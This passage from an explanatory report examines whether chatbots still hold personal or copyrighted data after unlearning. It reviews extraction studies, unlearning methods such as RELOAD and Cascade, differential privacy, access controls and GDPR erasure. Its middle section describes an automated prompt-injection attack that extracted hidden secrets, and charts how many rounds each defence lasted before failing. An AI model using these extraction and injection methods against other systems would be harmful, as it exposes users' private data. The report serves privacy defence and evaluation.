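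Cooper, who worked on both of the extraction studies above, considers the measurement behind that figure invalid. It counted any match of five words, even a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table". It also pooled the matches from 100 replies for each excerpt, which together contained roughly 100 times as much text as the book. If a phrase appeared once in the replies and six times in the book, all six places counted as memorised. The summaries in the prompts followed the order of the original sentences and could contain some of their wording, so they may have supplied some of the text that counted as memorised.

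Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests across authors, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but about three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of at least 50 words. If only those longer matches are counted, the models reproduced less than 3% of a typical book.

The evidence of memorisation is stronger for a few books. Matches of at least 50 words between GPT-4o's output and the novel *Coraline* covered 68.9% of the book, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine extraction. The revised paper also compares the results with unrelated books and finds far fewer matches. This helps to rule out chance, but it cannot show how much the summaries revealed. A better control would be a summary, made in the same way, of a book published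 after the models were trained.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has published both as original weights and as a version trained to follow instructions. The original produced a lot of matching text and the instruction-trained version very little, but fine-tuning the instruction-trained version brought most of it back. They conclude that instruction training hides memorised text without removing it. The result depends on the same five-word measure, but agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found in ChatGPT using a stricter measure.

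Fine-tuning changes the weights, so none of this happened in the product the public uses. Developers can pay to fine-tune some commercial models, but someone typing questions into a chatbot can't.

### Which claims each case supports

| Case | Did the model hold it? | Did the chatbot state it? | Did the developer believe it was gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text from ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
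| Books from four models | Yes, for the passages recovered | Yes, through developer interfaces | Not shown |
| Books from fine-tuned models | Yes, for the long matches | Only after further training | Not shown |
| "David Mayer" | Probably, though a web search could explain the replies | Yes, under another form of the name | No; OpenAI called the block a mistake |
| The other blocked names | Not shown | Not shown | OpenAI did not say |

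The last column contains no clear "yes". The companies had tried to stop their models from reciting training text, but there is no sign that they thought they had deleted these books or web pages from the weights. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that the copies had never existed, not that it had removed them. The closest case is the GitHub code that Copilot returned after its owners had made it private, but that code apparently came from a search engine's cache.

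None of these cases shows a commercial model revealing information that its developer had removed from the weights. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the companies don't publish what they have agreed to remove. A user who obtained such information would normally have no way of knowing that it was supposed to have been removed.

### Inventions that look like leaks

When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene in which a tall, pale figure steps out of the trees to face the character Ser Waymar. The novel has a very similar scene, but none of GPT-4.1's text matched the book closely enough to count as extraction, so its score was zero. A reader who only vaguely remembered the novel could easily have mistaken the passage for a copy.

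An exact match can also be misleading, because the prompt may have contained the text, and common phrases and predictable lists can match by chance. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore measures how likely a model is to produce comparable text that was not in its training data, and counts a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly above that baseline.

Whether a chatbot has memorized a private detail is judged by how easily it could have guessed it. Length doesn't help, because a postcode or a date of birth is far shorter than 37 words. A chatbot that always gives the most common blood type will be right about many people without having any data about them, but it is much less likely to guess a random insurance number correctly.

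The person asking often can't check whether a chatbot's answer is correct. Suppose a stranger asks for Holt's postcode and the chatbot answers "QX4 7LP". The answer has the right form and even the right area, and the chatbot may give it without any hedging. Holt would know it was wrong, but the stranger might report a leak or go to the wrong person's house. The LinkedIn user whose post prompted Lasso's investigation similarly mistook code that ChatGPT had invented for real code.

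A false statement that a chatbot makes up about a person can harm them as much as a leak, and a company may respond to both by blocking the output. But unlearning would be the wrong remedy for a made-up statement, because the training data contains no record of it to put in the forget set.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

No major company reports using unlearning on personal data. The laboratory results on its failures therefore suggest what could happen if a company relied on these methods, but they don't show what ChatGPT or Gemini does now.

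Tests on small models probably underestimate how much a product has memorised. Nasr and colleagues found that 0.29% of the tokens produced by a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.79% for the version with 65 billion. It is less clear whether unlearning would also be harder in larger models. The small models often lost general ability along with the forgotten facts, and a larger one might respond differently.

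Hu and colleagues' results are harder to apply to deployed chatbots, because their models learned each fact through intensive fine-tuning and their audit had access to the models' probabilities. Products can also have filters that the laboratory models lacked. But millions of people use these products and ask questions in far more ways than any experiment has covered.

Companies also change their chatbots without notice, so Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests within about a month. A result from a commercial chatbot may be impossible to reproduce once the company updates or withdraws the model, whereas anyone can repeat an experiment on published weights years later.

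Deployed chatbots, like the unlearned models in the laboratory, can fail to output information that they still contain. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to complete passages that it had produced in reply to other prompts, much as the unlearned models gave wrong answers about facts that were still in their weights.

A reliable result for ChatGPT might not hold for every chatbot built on the same model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites and found that eight let a visitor forge the earlier conversation, including messages that appear to come from the developer. A small arts charity is more likely to use a plugin like these than to build its own safeguards, so Holt would need to ask about the charity's chatbot separately.

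## Reducing the risk and testing claims of removal

Holt's old postcode can resurface by three routes: recovery, reintroduction and survival in another store. Most protections work against only one or two of them. A developer can act before training, during training, on the finished model or in the software around it.

### Before and during training

The simplest protection is to leave the postcode out of the training data. OWASP's 2025 advice on disclosure includes scrubbing or masking sensitive content before training. If a filter catches every document that gives the postcode, the model cannot memorise it. But filters miss some cases, such as a postcode that a newsletter splits across two lines. A filter strict enough to mask every postcode would also prevent the model from learning which codes belong to which villages. Filtering comes too late for Holt, because she asked for removal after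 the developer had trained the model.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data, including data that a filter missed. Suppose two training collections, *D* and *D*′, differ only in Holt's data. Training is differentially private if, for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*] + δ,

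and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. This has the same form as the definition of approximate unlearning, but the guarantee holds from the start. When Holt asks for removal, the model is already within the tolerance of one trained without her data, so the developer doesn't have to change it.

Let *p* be the chance that someone would get Holt's postcode right using a model trained without her data. If the model is trained with her data, the chance is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>*p* + δ, whatever questions they ask and even if they can inspect the weights. Suppose local knowledge narrows the postcode to 676 possibilities, so *p* is about 0.15%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the chance is at most about 0.4%. With ε = 8, the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing for this postcode.

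To achieve this, the software calculates separately how each training example would change the weights. It scales down any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. According to the online teaching text *Privacy, Data Leakage & Model Extraction*, a smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. Noise makes the model less accurate, and handling the examples separately takes more computing. The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as one unit of data. If the unit is a document and two documents print the postcode, ε effectively doubles, and the limit in the example rises from 0.4% to 1.1%.

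Retraining a model without the forget set prevents anyone from recovering information that appeared only in that set. Kang and colleagues estimate that retraining a large model may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so a developer could hardly do it for every removal request. Filtering, differential privacy and retraining also don't remove the grant application from the charity's index or stop a neighbour from pasting an old newsletter into the chatbot.

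### Unlearning that resists recovery

Unlearning takes less computing than retraining, but it creates a privacy risk. Most methods train on the forget set, so the developer has to keep Holt's data until it has been removed from the model. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that organisations often collect removal requests and process them in batches, which can leave the data in storage for months. Someone could steal it during that time.

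Their method, RELOAD, avoids this by saving one calculation at the end of training. The gradient, ∇*L*, records how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Because the total loss is a sum over the training examples,

∇*L*(*D*<sub>f</sub>) = ∇*L*(*D*) − ∇*L*(*D*<sub>r</sub>).

The developer can therefore delete Holt's data at once and later work out its gradient from the saved total and the retained data. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely connected with the forget set and trains the model again on retained data. On Llama 2 7B, removing information about invented authors took under eight minutes and involved less than 7% of the weights. The method only works if the developer saved the total gradient, which depends partly on the deleted data. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing the data from it would be difficult in practice but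 do not claim it is impossible.

Other researchers have tried to make removal harder to undo. A January 2026 method from Mahmood and colleagues made public facts about real people much harder to recover. It acts on the model's intermediate results, called representations. The researchers ask the model many questions about a person and compare its representations with those for other people. The average difference is a direction they call the person's activation signature. A temporary component weakens the part of each representation that points in this direction. The team then trains a small set of added weights to produce the same behaviour without the component.

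The remaining leakage varied with the type of question. The model revealed the person in 13% of tests that asked directly for a profile, 24% of those written in the style of a longer conversation, 33% of those in other languages and 34% of those that pressed it to answer. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from clues in the questions. The team had no Llama model trained without data about these people, so it could not measure how often that happened.

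Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to words associated with the person during the first ten tokens of a reply. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, this fell to about 5% of its original level. In a 3-billion-weight Llama, it tripled, although the replies never named the person. In an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, it rose elevenfold, although only 3% of replies named the person. A test that checked only the replies would have passed both of these models. The fall in the larger Llama also needs some caution, because the training directly penalises the person's name and the measure sometimes counts parts of the name.

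A statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from one trained without the TOFU benchmark's invented authors, but the team ran this experiment only once. The method also suppressed information about some musicians the model was supposed to remember and lowered accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions by 4.5 percentage points. The researchers do not claim complete deletion and warn that further training or new kinds of prompt might recover more information.

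### Cascade

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines three changes. It finds the parts of the model that respond more strongly to the forget set than to retained data, and trains them to respond less. It also compresses the representations of forgotten text, making them harder to tell apart. Finally, it lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, much as gradient ascent does.

They compared the result with a model trained without the forgotten authors. In the table, word overlap measures how closely a reply matches the forgotten answer, and extraction strength measures how easily the model reproduces that answer when probed. All scores run from 0 to 1.

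| Model | Version | Word overlap | Extraction strength | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Retrained | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Cascade | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | Retrained | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | Cascade | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Cascade scores lower than the retrained model on word overlap with the right answer but higher on extraction strength. A model that has never read about an author still gives answers that share many words with the right one, because a plausible wrong answer repeats much of the question. Cascade's replies share almost none, so it does not behave like a model that never saw the data. Its extraction strength is nearly three times the retrained model's on Llama and more than five times on Qwen, which suggests that much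 of the information remains.

The paper's summary score for forgetting hides this. The score keeps rising as word overlap falls, however low it gets, and it leaves out extraction strength. As a result, Cascade scores 0.72 on Llama, above the 0.69 of the retrained model, which never saw the data. This means the score is measuring suppression.

Cascade suppresses forgotten answers well. When researchers asked questions in five different ways and collected 4,400 replies, the forgotten answer appeared in 0.1% of replies on average. The rate was highest, at 0.25%, for direct requests to reproduce the answer. Cascade also lowered a Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 40.4% to 23.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general-knowledge test rose slightly. Another method reached 23.5% on the cybersecurity questions but cut the general-knowledge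 score from 62.2% to 26.9%, so it had damaged the model well beyond cybersecurity.

Yu and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations or a series of removal requests. Mahmood and colleagues tested a second round of removals, and the five people forgotten in the first round did not reappear. Neither method prevents a user from supplying the information again.

### Filters and prompt injection defences

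A filter on the model's output can block Holt's postcode whichever route it took, because every reply passes through the filter. This is the main reason Shumailov and colleagues recommend filters even after perfect unlearning. But a filter that matches "QX4 7ZJ" would miss a description of the house and would also block the postcode when Holt asks for help with her own letter.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared output filtering with other defences. The researchers put three invented secrets into a chatbot's hidden instructions. An automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and adapted them to the replies. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name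 or passages from its instructions. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model which instructions take priority | 247 |
| Rules at both the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
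| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds |

A short test would have been misleading. After 25 rounds, none of these defences had failed completely, though all those without an output filter had started to leak. With only their normal safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300.

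Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the set-ups with an output filter. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in all, so the 15,000 may refer to each set-up separately. Either way, the result is weaker than it looks, because the filter blocked replies that contained text from the hidden instructions and the scoring looked for the same text. A reply that conveyed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and still been counted as safe. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends for checking such defences.

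They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but combined defences did better in their tests. When they removed the output filter from the full combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score was 0.1, and a complete secret was worth 0.3, so no complete secret leaked. Several imperfect defences together therefore offered considerable protection, though they required more processing and created more chances to block an innocent request.

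The secrets in this experiment were in the context window, so the results provide little evidence of how well the same instructions would protect a fact in the weights. An output filter would work the same way in either case, provided it recognised the fact.

### Limiting what the model can reach

OWASP advises developers to expect these defences to fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its 2026 Top 10 recommends assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its outputs can go. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, calls in an OWASP press release for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

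For a document store, this means checking permissions before a search copies anything into the context window. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists this check among the new edition's recommendations. The charity's software could skip Holt's old application unless the employee asking the question is allowed to read it. A hidden instruction might still make the model request the application, but the model can't reveal text it never receives. The check has to use the employee's permissions, because the chatbot may have access to every file.

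OWASP also recommends giving a model fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions, and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions that the system cannot reverse. These measures reduce the harm from surviving copies and from documents that would reintroduce removed information. But someone has to keep the permissions up to date, and approvals slow the work down. The chatbot will also give worse answers when it needs a document that the rules exclude.

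Access rules cannot protect information in the model's weights this way. The software can leave one grant application out of a search, but it needs the weights to answer any question. Holt's postcode is not stored in a separate place among them that the software could lock for one user and open for another. The developer could train different models for people with different permissions, but everyone using a given model would still use all of its weights.

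An instruction not to reveal the postcode does not restrict access to it. OWASP warned in 2025 that models may not follow such instructions and that prompt injection can bypass them. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* says there is "no guaranteed way to make LLMs keep secrets".

### Deletion that follows every copy

Deleting a surviving copy protects Holt more reliably than restricting access to it, but only if the charity can find the copy. Elevate's *AI Data Protection in 2026*, a consultancy's account of OWASP's data security guide, recommends recording where each copy came from. When the charity's software divides a grant application into passages, it should link every passage and embedding to the original. Deleting the application can then trigger deletion of everything derived from it. The records should also show which training runs used the application, so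 that the developer knows which models may need unlearning. Elevate adds that such records rarely connect embeddings to their sources.

An organisation can test removal without using anyone's real data. It creates an invented record, lets the system copy and summarise it, deletes the original and then searches the databases, logs, embeddings, backups and agent memories for what remains. The search may miss a summary that uses different words, so someone also needs to ask the chatbot about the record.

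Keeping these records takes work and storage, and the records may contain personal data. They also cover only the copies the organisation knows about. The programmers whose code survived in Bing's cache could have kept perfect records of their own systems and still missed the cached copy.

### What a credible test includes

Kang and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for measuring or verifying unlearning. They distinguish evaluation, which measures how well a method worked, from verification, which aims to certify the result within a stated limit. Most of the experiments on language models are evaluations.

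The best way to test a claim of removal is to compare the model with one trained in the same way without the forget set. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a low score means that the information is gone or only suppressed, as Cascade's results show. Where retraining is impractical, a standard method, according to Kang and colleagues, is membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. But it tests for the influence of that text, so it may miss a fact that the model learned from several sources.

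The questions should vary in wording, format and language, and include the kinds of follow-up that Pan and Wang found could bring answers back. Each question also needs many replies because, as the leak@k measure reflects, a fact missing from one reply may appear in another. If 300 independent replies to a question contain no leak, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no leaks only 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5% of the time. The true rate could still be 0.5%, in which case the fact would appear about five times in 1,000 replies.

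Interpreting any of these results requires two further checks. The tester has to work out how often someone would guess correctly by chance, given the clues in the question and any earlier feedback. The tester also has to confirm that the model still answers ordinary questions, follows instructions and uses information that the user supplies, because a broken model would also seem to have forgotten the data.

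A white-box audit, like the one by Hu and colleagues, examines a model's internals for traces of the data that do not appear in its replies. It should cover the version the developer releases, because compression or further training can bring removed information back. Yu and colleagues recommend independent auditing, partly because stronger unlearning methods could help companies make unverified claims of removal.

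The table matches each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it supports.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| No leak in one reply to a direct question | The chatbot did not state the fact on that occasion |
| No leak across many wordings and languages | It rarely states the fact in response to these kinds of question |
| No leak over several turns | It also withstands the kinds of follow-up tested |
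| No leak in many replies to the same question | The rate for that question is probably below a calculated limit |
| Results that match a retrained model's | On these measures, it behaves as if it had never seen the data |
| An unsuccessful white-box audit | The methods tried could not recover the fact from the weights |
| A mathematical guarantee | The data's influence on the weights is zero or within a stated limit |
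| A successful trial deletion | The process reached every store that the tester searched |

A developer who has only the first four kinds of evidence can say that the chatbot rarely reveals the postcode. To say that the model has unlearned it, the developer needs at least a good match with a retrained model and an audit that fails to find the postcode, and a better audit could still disprove the claim. Only a guarantee covers methods that nobody has tried. None of this evidence about the model shows that the charity's index is clean.

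### Whether suppression satisfies a duty to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in several situations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists three: the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, the person withdraws consent, or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. How the right applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data.

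Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. On that view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model's weights, so keeping Holt's postcode out of replies could be enough.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was less favourable to developers in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

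This test leaves some room for suppression. If a developer keeps the weights private and neither questions nor realistic attacks can produce Holt's postcode, the developer could argue that the risk is insignificant. This would be much harder to argue for a model with public weights, since anyone could run an audit like Hu and colleagues'. According to the opinion, regulators can also order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the training data or, where a lesser measure is not enough, the model itself. The opinion does not set a technical standard for erasing one person's data from the weights.

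The chatbot companies' commitments mostly concern outputs or future training, not the weights of existing models. The Munich ruling on song lyrics supports a stricter approach, but it was a copyright case and does not settle what Article 17 requires.

The GDPR applies much more clearly to the charity's records. The grant application, the passages in the index and the saved memory are all identifiable copies of personal data. If Holt has a right to have them erased and no exception applies, hiding them from the chatbot while keeping them on the server would not count as erasure.
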